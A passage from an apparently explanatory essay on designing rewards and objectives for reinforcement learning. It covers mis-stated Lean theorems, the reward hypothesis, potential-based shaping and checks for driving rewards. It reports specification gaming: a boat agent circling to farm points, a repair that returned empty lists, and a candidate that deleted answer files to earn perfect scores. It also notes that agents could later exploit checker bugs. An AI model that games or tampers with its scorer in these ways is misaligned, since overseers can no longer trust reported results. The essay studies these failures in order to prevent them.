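Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. An agent rewarded for proving it could search forever without earning a reward. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the statement had accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and at most 2, no such n would exist, and Lean would accept a trivial proof that earned the full reward.

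Mismatches also occur in published work. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of 290 theorems with such code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. The main result of one paper is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with checked code could easily assume that the code covered its main theorem.

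Long definitions make statements harder to check. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. Understanding the statement requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-written library. The Xena post treats the proof as the best evidence that these definitions are right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably make the theorem false. The proof is weaker evidence against mistakes that make the theorem easier to prove, such as a definition that lets too many groups onto the list.

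The Riemann hypothesis was easier to check in this respect, although Levent Alpöge's proof, released on November 20, 2026, runs to 17 million lines of Lean. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had reported the statement more than a year earlier, so nobody could have tailored it to this proof. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Volunteers put it in a separate file that imported only Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

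Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also compared the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official versions and found them byte-for-byte identical. This matters because altering the library's definition of the zeta function could have changed what the hypothesis meant without changing its wording.

The checker can contain bugs too. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding them, and Lean's developers published two accounts of such bugs in August 2026. Lean now comes with four additional checkers. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that its method is consistent, provided that set theory is. Another, con-ron, is a translation of con-leche into another programming language, which guards against faults in the software used to build the original.

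Both accepted the Riemann proof, as did Lean's official checker and several others. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to. For now, the extra checkers guard mainly against accidental errors and the possibility that agents will later exploit bugs without being asked.

### A procedure before training

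A designer can apply these lessons to most simulators and scorers in four steps:

1. Use exact arithmetic wherever possible. If it is too slow for the whole search, use a fast scorer to find promising candidates and an exact one to rescore them. If only an estimate is available, make it err against the candidate.

2. Run the optimiser briefly with the aim of breaking the programs. Include a problem whose best possible score is known, because any higher score reveals an error. Also try extreme inputs, empty outputs and missing files. Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software. Its repair for a sorting program always returned an empty list, which the tests counted as sorted. In another experiment, a candidate deleted the files of correct answers, and the scorer then gave perfect marks to it and its competitors. The designer should keep the answers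 and the scoring code where candidates cannot change them.

3. Rescore the best candidates with a second program that shares as little as possible with the first. When Georgiev and colleagues searched for overlapping triangles that covered the smallest area, they calculated the area with a geometry library and checked it separately by sampling points. A second scorer does not help if it repeats the first one's mistake, just as ten proof checkers will all accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

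4. Ask someone who knows the subject to examine the highest-scoring solutions, since a random sample may miss the errors that the search has found. Lehman and colleagues describe how Marc Schoenauer evolved maps of underground rock to match the echoes of controlled explosions. The maps scored very well on a standard geological criterion, but an expert dismissed them as impossible because they showed chaotic piles of many-sided rocks.

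The designer should repeat these steps after every repair. William Punch and a group of physicists used a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms to search for low-energy arrangements. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected the model, and the next search found an arrangement that broke another physical law.

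## Choosing the form of the objective: what a single number can express

A designer with a sound simulator and scorer still has to decide what kind of score to use. The usual choice is a single reward at each step. In 2004 Richard Sutton, Barto's co-author, defended this choice with the reward hypothesis, the claim that all goals and purposes can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected sum of a single number, or scalar, that the agent receives. When a reward fails, the designer has picked the wrong numbers if the hypothesis is true, but if it is false, the goal may be one that no numbers can express.

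### When the reward hypothesis holds

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out the exact conditions under which a single numerical reward can express a goal. It treats a goal as a preference between histories, which are records of everything the agent observes and does. Because chance affects what happens, the preference must also rank lotteries over histories. One policy is better than another if, from some point on, it always produces the preferred lottery. The reward must be Markov, meaning it depends only on the latest step.

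Under these assumptions, they proved that a Markov reward can represent a preference if and only if the preference meets five axioms. The first four come from the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern.

| Axiom | What it requires | Someone who violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, one is better or they are equally good | A person who cannot rank a walk on the beach against breakfast, and does not find them equally good either |
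| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | A diner who prefers soup to salad, salad to pasta, and pasta to soup |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change their order | A gambler who prefers a certain £3,000 to an 80% chance of £4,000, but a 20% chance of £4,000 to a 25% chance of £3,000 |
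| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B | A passenger who would like to arrive early but would not accept any risk of death, however small, to do so |
| Temporal γ-indifference | An earlier step may shrink the difference between two futures by a fixed factor, but may not reverse it | A diner who usually prefers fish to pasta, but prefers pasta after having fish for lunch |

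The gambler's case is a version of the Allais paradox. The second pair of bets is the first pair with a 75% chance of winning nothing added to each bet, yet many people switch their preference. The beach and breakfast examples come from Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), who point out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that using a Markov reward forces the goal to obey all five axioms. A designer who thinks some values are incomparable, or who wants a robot to prize certainty for its own sake, cannot express that in such a reward.

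The first four axioms guarantee that every history h has a utility u(h), and that the better lottery is the one with the higher expected utility. The designer could then define the reward for each step as the change in u, but computing it might require remembering the entire history. The fifth axiom removes that requirement. In terms of utility, it demands that for any step t and any two futures A and B:

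u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Let B be the empty history, with utility 0, and call the utility of the single step its reward, r(t). The equation becomes:

u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(A)

The value of a history is therefore the reward for its first step plus the discounted value of the rest. Many learning algorithms use this relation to improve their estimates after each step rather than only at the end of an episode.

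In the theorem, the discount γ(t) can differ from step to step, but most systems use a fixed one, so the result does not guarantee that an ordinary discounted reward will be enough. Psychologists have also shown that people's choices often violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. That answers the objection to the theorem, but a designer still needs a preference that meets the axioms, and the people the agent serves may not have such a preference.

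### A goal that no Markov reward can express

Suppose a robot paints the front door of a house and then the back door, each either red or blue. The owner wants the doors to match and does not mind which colour they are. The robot's state records only which door it is facing. Let F be the reward for painting the front door a given colour, and B the reward for the back door. Without discounting:

J(red, red) + J(blue, blue) = F(red) + B(red) + F(blue) + B(blue)

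J(red, blue) + J(blue, red) = F(red) + B(blue) + F(blue) + B(red)

The two matching policies' combined score always equals the two mismatched policies' combined score. If both matching policies scored higher than both mismatched ones, their total would be larger, so no Markov reward can achieve this. For example, if a red front door earns 3 and a blue one 1, while a red back door earns 2 and a blue one 4, each matching policy earns 5. But red followed by blue earns 7. If both matching policies tie for the highest score, all four policies tie. Discounting multiplies the back door's rewards by γ in both totals, so the totals remain equal.

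This adapts an example from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* by Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in which an agent has to choose different actions in two states. They proved that Markov reward functions cannot express every task, whether one defines a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. In another of their examples, an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, but any direction is acceptable.

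Such tasks also arise outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of these sets had no suitable reward. The more the acceptable policies differed from one another, the less often a suitable reward existed.

Adding the colour of the front door to the robot's state solves the door problem, because a reward of 1 for painting the back door the same colour then works. The original goal violates temporal γ-indifference because the better colour for the back door depends on an earlier step. Whether a reward can express a goal therefore depends on how the designer describes the state, and changing that description can often remove the limit.

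It also matters whether acceptable policies must score equally. Suppose the owner wants at least one red door. If the three acceptable policies tie, then by the arithmetic above the all-blue policy must tie with them. But a reward of 1 for each red door gives the acceptable policies scores of 2, 1 and 1, and the all-blue policy 0. This ranks every acceptable policy above the unacceptable one, but it also favours two red doors over one, which the owner never asked for.

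Abel and colleagues provide an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, it calculates how often each policy visits each state. It then looks for rewards that give all the acceptable policies equal value, and a higher value than every unacceptable policy that differs from one of them by a single action. The designer must know the environment exactly, because a task can be expressible in each of two environments even though no single reward works in both.

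### Other forms of objective

When one Markov reward will not do, the designer can choose among several other forms.

| Form | What the optimiser maximises | Example for a delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| One Markov reward | The expected discounted sum of the reward | Earn 10 for each parcel and lose 1 for each minute |
| Separate objectives | f(J₁, …, Jₖ), where each J is the expected return for one objective | Make the worse of the speed and safety scores as high as possible |
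| Constraint | J₁, considering only policies that keep J₂ within a limit | Deliver as many parcels as possible, with at most one complaint per round on average |
| Temporal logic | The probability that a statement about the whole run is true | Never enter the playground, and eventually return to the depot |
| Reward machine | The expected discounted sum of a reward that depends on a small memory | Earn 10 for a delivery only if the robot scanned the parcel first |

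Keeping objectives separate allows a system to choose compromises that a weighted sum never selects. Suppose route A scores 10 for safety and 0 for speed, route C scores 0 and 10, and route B scores 4 on both. If safety has weight w and speed has weight 1 − w, the weighted scores of A, C and B are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Whatever the value of w, at least one of A and C scores 5 or more, so the weighted sum never selects B. Of these three routes, a rule that maximises the lower of the two original scores selects B.

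The designer must then decide whether to apply the rule to each trip or to the averages. A robot that chooses between A and C by coin toss averages 5 on both measures and so beats B on the averages, although every trip is either unsafe or slow. Applying the rule to each trip prevents this. It still produces a single number per trip, which the designer could give as an ordinary reward at the end if the state kept a running total of both scores.

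Some designers want safety to come first, with speed used only to break ties. If both measures vary continuously, no single number can represent this order. Each level of safety would need its own interval of numbers for the different speeds, and the number line cannot contain uncountably many intervals that don't overlap. Even a very large penalty only approximates the order. If a collision carries a penalty of 1,000, a 0.05% risk of collision lowers the average score by 0.5, so a robot would accept that risk to gain 1 point for speed.

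**Constraints** suit goals with a natural limit, but Bowling and colleagues show that constraints can violate independence and continuity. Suppose the robot may cause at most one complaint per round on average. The main road allows 10 deliveries with no complaints, while a shortcut allows 12 with two complaints, so the robot must take the main road. Now suppose the robot spends half its rounds in a warehouse, making 5 deliveries and causing no complaints. The shortcut now averages 8.5 deliveries and one complaint per round, which is within the limit, and the main road averages only 7.5 deliveries. The robot switches to the shortcut, although neither street has changed. A designer who limits an average must therefore decide whether rounds below the limit may offset rounds above it.

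**Temporal logic** builds statements from words such as "always", "eventually" and "until", and it can express a strict "never". A robot that runs forever with a one-in-a-million chance of entering the playground at each step is certain to enter eventually, so it scores 0 under a rule against ever entering. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a penalty of 1 for each entry, its expected discounted penalty is only 0.0001. The drawback is that each run either satisfies the statement or does not. In an environment without chance, a policy that always takes the same action in a given state can only score 0 or 1, so at least two of any three such policies must tie.

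**Reward machines** let the reward depend on history. The door-painting robot would need a memory with three settings: nothing painted, front door red and front door blue. The designer has to know in advance which past events matter. Letting the reward depend on the full history removes that requirement, but the number of possible histories grows quickly. With two actions per step, there are more than a million possible sequences of 20 actions, far too many to learn about separately.

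*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 forms of objective and determines, for all 289 ordered pairs, whether the first can express everything the second can. Temporal logic, reward machines and long-run average reward can each express something that the other two cannot. A long-run average, for instance, ignores anything that happens only once, so it cannot distinguish a robot that breaks a vase on its first day from one that never does.

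No form was both highly expressive and easy to optimise with current methods. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive forms are intractable in general, though they did not study this in detail. Some of their results also depend on impractically large objectives. For example, the version with separate objectives needs one reward function for every combination of state, action and next state to reach its full power, which means 40,000 functions for an environment with 100 states and four actions. Their comparison also covers only policies that act on the current state, and it assumes a fixed discount. It is therefore more useful for learning what each form cannot express than for ranking the forms for practical use.

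### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further than the reward hypothesis by proposing that intelligence, including perception, language and social skills, can be understood as serving to maximise reward. Their example is an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn to recognise pebbles, understand the tides, persuade people to help and even build a company. They also argued that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk, and that a method for the general problem will cover special cases.

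Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that the scalar is the special case, a list of rewards with only one entry. They point out that weighted sums miss some compromises, as with route B. An agent that learns about each objective separately can also adapt quickly when priorities change, whereas an agent that has seen only the total cannot tell how much each objective contributed to it.

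Vamplew and colleagues draw part of their evidence against scalar rewards from biology. Evolution may have a single objective, reproductive success, but animals have separate drives such as hunger, thirst and avoiding pain, and the importance of each changes with circumstances. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a scalar reward can also be higher for food when the animal is hungry, provided that hunger is part of the state. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent trained on one number might develop separate internal drives, but think it is more practical to design them explicitly.

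Their safety argument does not depend on what a scalar can express in theory. They compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligent machine that uses up all resources to make paperclips. Keeping the objectives separate would not prevent this if the designer left out human welfare, but it would make some mistakes easier to find. An agent with separate scores can report how much safety it gave up for speed, and refer an unfamiliar trade-off to a person. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot getting loose in an automated factory whose controller has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. If nobody is available to decide, the controller could shut the factory down.

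The two sides are partly answering different questions. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton mainly ask what abilities could emerge from maximising a reward, and they do not say which reward would produce an agent that people want. A designer has to choose a reward, and can keep separate scores for inspection even if the learning algorithm receives only their sum.

### How easily people can use each form

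In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) borrow a distinction from linguistics. A goal's syntax is how someone writes it and combines it with other goals, and its semantics is the behaviour it favours. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, because the designer could double every reward without changing which policy is best. Two goals can favour much the same behaviour but differ in usefulness. "Cook at home more" is a better starting point for a plan than "eat out less", because it is easier to think of a dish to cook than all the restaurants to avoid.

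Abel and Ho also show why a designer should combine goals before looking for behaviour that achieves them. A rat that wants a large cheese and a small one to its left will curve left on its way to the large one, and it will curve right if the small one is to its right. Averaging the two paths sends the rat straight to the large cheese, so it misses both small ones. A rat with the combined goal would plan a route that collects all three.

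The form of an objective also has to suit the people who use it. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, tested this with fifteen people who were not AI experts. The participants watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. For each video, they tried to specify the behaviour both as a goal, by choosing the facts that should be true at the end, and as a reward, by assigning points to combinations of facts and actions.

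The researchers expected goals to be easier to get right than rewards, but only 17.8% of the goals were correct, compared with 46.7% of the rewards. The most common mistake was to include a temporary fact, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", in a goal that required the robot to have put the suitcase down. When five new participants saw videos that showed facts becoming false, 73.3% of the goals and 66.7% of the rewards were correct. In another version, 15 participants assigned points to facts alone, and both figures were 66.7%.

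The scoring in the main study favoured rewards. A reward counted as correct if it produced the behaviour in the video, even if it also allowed other behaviour, while an incomplete goal counted as wrong. Leaving out these ambiguous rewards lowers the success rate for rewards to 37.8%, still about twice the rate for goals. But the samples were small, and the tasks involved no chance and only six or seven facts. The follow-up results suggest that the two forms are about equally easy to get right once people understand what a goal means.

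Participants still preferred goals. Rewards took them about 80% longer to write than goals, and they rated the work as more demanding (12.7 versus 9.4 on a 20-point scale).

Another 15 people saw a finished specification and chose which of three videos showed the behaviour it would produce. They were right 93.3% of the time for goals and 91.1% for rewards. Guessing would have given 33%, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for writing a specification from scratch. They still suggest that a designer could check a non-expert's specification by showing them several behaviours, including the one it produces, and asking which one they meant.

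## Writing a reward by hand

A designer who has settled on a single reward still has to write the formula. This means listing the outcomes that matter, deciding how to measure each one, weighting them against one another, and checking that the total ranks behaviour as people would. A self-driving taxi is a useful example because all four stages are hard.

### Listing, measuring and weighting outcomes

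An outcome missing from the list has a weight of zero. If the reward covers progress and collisions but not comfort, the taxi can brake and swerve sharply without penalty. The opposite mistake is to count something twice. A collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty both cover damage to the taxi, but the designer can't drop either one, because only the collision penalty covers injured pedestrians and only the repair penalty covers ordinary wear. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to other objects, and damage to the taxi, then removing the last part.

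If the designer measures progress as the share of the route completed, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same, on average, as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the taxi that cancels. Comfort is even harder to measure. Late braking can frighten a passenger even when the car was never in danger, and surveys rely on people's own reports. The designer could instead record whether passengers book again, but that also depends on the fare.

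The usual formula is a weighted sum, so the designer needs an exchange rate between minutes, injuries and fines. One proposal is to express everything in money, based on what people would pay for each outcome, though some of what people care about may have no such price. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. At that rate, avoiding a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $11.60, which the designer can compare with the value of the time a faster route saves.

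### Rewarding outcomes, not methods

Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved", and Russell and Norvig's textbook gives nearly the same rule. A method that usually works can be wrong in a particular case. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, encourages steady driving but also discourages the taxi from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

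Outcomes the owner cares about can conflict too. Accelerating out of danger burns fuel, so a penalty for fuel use slightly discourages it. But the owner pays for fuel, and with the right weights the best compromise is one the owner would accept. Staying in lane is different because nobody wants it for its own sake, so the owner gains nothing when the taxi gives up safety to do it.

Designers break the rule because rewards for outcomes are often sparse, meaning the agent seldom receives one, as in proof search. A robot that must choose the correct exit from three at each of ten junctions will reach its goal by chance about once in 59,000 attempts. The obvious remedy is reward shaping, which adds rewards to guide learning. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) points out that even Sutton and Barto do this in their book, where one agent receives a bonus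 that encourages exploration.

### Bonuses that create loops

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on shaping, gives a numerical example of the problem. Each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal has a reward of 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. Without discounting, enough repetitions will earn more than reaching the goal.

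OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored 20% more than human players on average.

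### Potential-based shaping

A bonus creates a loop when the agent can collect it again without first giving it back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which usually estimates how promising the state is. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the normal reward plus

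F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting, this works like height on a hill. The agent gains reward by climbing and loses the same amount by coming down, so any route that returns to its starting point earns no net bonus.

The proof for the discounted case takes a few lines. Over an episode of three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

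The terms γΦ(s₁) and γ²Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. For an episode of n steps, the shaped return G′ is

G′ = G + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The agent can't choose its starting state, so subtracting Φ(s₀) affects every policy equally. The term γⁿΦ(sₙ) can differ between policies because the agent's actions can determine where and when the episode ends. The designer removes it by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. If the interaction never ends, the term shrinks to zero, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In either case, J(π) falls by the same amount for every policy, which preserves the entire ranking of policies.

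The condition that final states have zero potential is easy to overlook. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the other gives no reward but has a potential of 1,000. If the state before them has a potential of 0 and γ is 0.9, the good exit is worth 100 + 9 = 109 after shaping and the bad one is worth 900, so the agent will choose the bad exit. Setting both potentials to zero corrects this. Many training programs also cut episodes off after a fixed number of steps. The state where the agent stops then counts as final, and its potential must be zero for that episode, though it can keep its usual value when the agent passes through it.

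A three-state example shows how potential-based shaping differs from an ordinary bonus. An agent starts in A and can move to B. From B it can go back to A or on to the goal, C. Reaching C earns 10 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9. The designer could add a bonus of 3 for every step towards C, or a shaping reward based on potentials of 0 for A, 3 for B and 0 for C.

| Route | Return without shaping | Return with the bonus | Return with potentials |
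|---|---|---|---|
| A to B to C | 9 | 14.7 | 9 |
| Back and forth between A and B forever | 0 | 15.8 | 0 |

With the simple bonus, the agent does better by never reaching the goal. With potentials, moving from A to B earns 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7, and leaving B in either direction gives a shaping reward of −3. The direct route earns 2.7 + 0.9 × (10 − 3) = 9, the same as without shaping. Each trip from A to B and back earns 2.7 − 0.9 × 3 = 0. The agent still receives 2.7 for its first good move, long before it has found C.

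The ideal potential for a state is the best return the agent can get from there, which is 9 for A and 10 for B. With those values, both correct moves earn 0 in total and going back to A earns −1.9, so the agent can recognise a mistake by looking one step ahead. A designer who knew these values would hardly need a learner, but a rough estimate can help. In one experiment that Klassen describes, an agent crossing a grid receives a reward of −1 per step, and each attempted move succeeds 80% of the time. Reaching a goal d squares away should take about d/0.8 steps, so the designer can use −d/0.8 as the potential.

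The same method can reward milestones. In another experiment, the agent must collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rises with each flag. This works only if the state records which flags the agent has. If the agent could drop a flag, it would lose the bonus for that flag, so it could not gain extra reward by repeatedly dropping the flag and picking it up. Gran Turismo Sophy had a similar safeguard, which matched the reward for gaining on a car with a penalty for losing ground to it.

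Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential-based form is necessary when the designer has no further knowledge of the environment. Any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling all of it, could then make a worse policy optimal. An ordinary bonus can still be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to show that it is.

The theorem does not show whether the original reward is right. DeepMind (2020) describes the CoastRunners targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. According to OpenAI, however, the game did not directly reward progress around the course. If the targets had been the only source of reward, making them potential-based would have given every policy the same return, so the designer would also have needed to reward finishing the race.

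### Eight checks on a reward

Knox and colleagues list eight checks a designer can make on any reward. Failing any of the top four in the table reveals an error, while failing any of the others is a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Example from driving |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward favours a method, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | A bonus for keeping to the centre of the lane |
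| Order of preference | People agree that one drive is better, but the other has the higher return | Crashing halfway scores more than staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | Risky behaviour scores well at a failure rate people would not accept | Driving scores more than parking despite a crash every kilometre |
| Learnable loophole | Trained agents misbehave in a way the reward encourages | Driving in circles to collect the reward for progress |
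| Missing outcome | Something people care about has no effect on the score | Passengers' comfort |
| Redundant outcome | Two terms measure the same thing | Collision and repair penalties both cover damage to the car |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer keeps changing the reward to suit the learner | Cutting the collision penalty because the car will not move |
| Incomplete description | The designer has not stated the discount factor, the length of a time step or when episodes end | Giving the reward formula alone |

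To test a suspected loophole, the designer can edit the bad behaviour out of a recorded drive, changing as little else as possible, and compare the returns of the two versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably encourages the behaviour.

The details in the last check can change what the agent learns. If a time step lasts a tenth of a second, a discount factor of 0.99 halves the weight of a reward for about every seven seconds of delay. A collision one minute ahead then counts about 0.2% as much as an immediate one.

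Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 published papers on reinforcement learning for driving, and studied ten of them in detail, often by writing to the authors. They judged that 13 clearly used shaping and two more arguably did. The rewards encouraged cars to steer straight, pass other vehicles or stay in the same lane, among other things. None of the eight shaping papers they studied in detail separated the shaping from the reward for outcomes or discussed whether the shaping was safe. One reported that its cars failed to find the best line round a racetrack, partly because the reward kept them near the centre.

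To check the order of preference, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten rewards, and seven gave the crash the higher score. One of the seven came with CARLA, an open driving simulator, and gives 1 point per metre but deducts only 0.00002 points for total collision damage. A car that drives 500 metres and crashes therefore scores about 501, after small adjustments for speed and leaving its lane, while the parked car scores 0.

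### How much risk a reward allows

The other two rewards rank parking above a guaranteed crash, but a designer also needs to know how likely a crash must be before parking scores higher than driving. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 100 points per crash. If it crashes every 100 kilometres on average, it scores zero, the same as a car that never leaves the garage. This crash rate is the reward's indifference point. A car that crashes every 101 kilometres on average scores more than a parked one, so the designer has implicitly approved that crash rate.

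More generally, the indifference point is the probability of success, p, at which

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

One of the two rewards is for crossing an intersection. It adds 1 for getting across, and deducts 10 for a collision and 0.01 for each fifth of a second. Waiting until time runs out scores −1, a successful crossing 0.8 and a crash halfway −10.1. Trying to cross therefore scores the same on average as waiting when p, the probability of success, is 0.835, or about five successful crossings for every crash. Each crossing covers about 20 metres, so a car that crashes every 0.11 kilometres scores as well as one that stays parked.

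The other reward was stricter, with an indifference point of 1.02 kilometres per crash. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the rate of police-recorded collisions among American drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group that crashes most often, and multiplied it by 37 to represent drunk drivers of that age. Under the strictest published reward, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as those drunk teenagers and still be acceptable. This implies roughly 2,000 kilometres between crashes for a drunk teenager and 75,000 for a sober one. If a car earns 1 point per kilometre, requiring it to be even as safe as a sober teenager would take a crash penalty of about 75,000 points.

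These estimates depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, and they ignore discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. But the gap is so large that different assumptions probably would not close it.

A realistic crash penalty could stop the car from learning to drive. An untrained car crashes so often that parking is its best policy, so it may never get enough practice to improve. Knox and colleagues say the designer can start from a reasonably competent policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. In the second approach, the small penalty is temporary shaping, and the final stage of training uses the correct reward.

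### Rewards overfitted to an algorithm

Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 experts, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error, adjusting it after each round of training. Such adjustments are reasonable when the agent's behaviour reveals an outcome the formula left out. It is riskier to keep adjusting the reward until one algorithm performs well, because the result may depend on that algorithm.

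Booth and colleagues tested this in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its fitness is the number of steps, out of 200, that it spends not hungry. A reward assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

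They trained agents with 5,196 such rewards, using the standard Q-learning algorithm with different discount factors and learning rates (the size of each update). They then ranked the rewards by the fitness the agents accumulated during training. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Changing the discount factor or the learning rate gave tau values between 0.04 and 0.12, so a reward's rank under one setting was almost unrelated to its rank under another.

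Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. The rankings of 107 expert-written rewards under four algorithms had correlations between −0.08 and 0.25. With one reward, agents trained with DDQN were free of hunger for an average of 232,055 steps over 5,000 episodes, while those trained with A2C averaged 107. The gap narrowed when the researchers repeated the test 30 times, but it remained statistically significant.

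Since fitness accumulated throughout training, these rankings reflect how fast the agents learned as well as how good they became. Changing the discount factor also changes the objective, so some disagreement between those rankings is expected. Even so, a reward that works well with one algorithm may work badly with another, so it is unfair to compare algorithms using a reward tuned for one of them.

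Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning an hour each to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. Only 47% submitted a reward whose best policy was right for every placement of the food and water, although 83% submitted one that worked when the two were close together. Nearly all (97%) used shaping, though every available algorithm could learn from the plain reward of 1 for each step without hunger. For two of the four algorithms, that plain reward was also the best of the 107 rewards.

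Most mistakes came from treating the reward as a grade for each state. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking of states seems sensible. The agent collects 0.3 at most steps there, whereas a trip to the food risks a series of −1s on the way back. Of the 30 participants, 83% graded states this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

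The study also found that 15 of 22 participants (68%) had overfitted their rewards. Booth and colleagues counted a reward as overfitted if, with any of three standard algorithms, another reward the participant had tried but not submitted produced at least 20,000 more hunger-free steps. Over 5,000 episodes, that is four steps in every 200, so even fairly small differences count as overfitting. The finding about invalid rewards is more worrying, because a better algorithm would only follow the wrong objective more closely.

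They advise defining two rewards, one that states the task and one that helps the agent learn. The designer can then tune the learning reward freely and judge every agent by the task reward.

### Comparing a reward with people's preferences

Trial and error is slow partly because the designer has to train an agent to test each reward. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a measure that requires no new training for each candidate. Somebody who knows the task ranks a set of trajectories, which are records of what an agent did. The designer calculates the return of each trajectory under the proposed reward and compares the two rankings. The trajectory alignment coefficient is Kendall's tau for this comparison:

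σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

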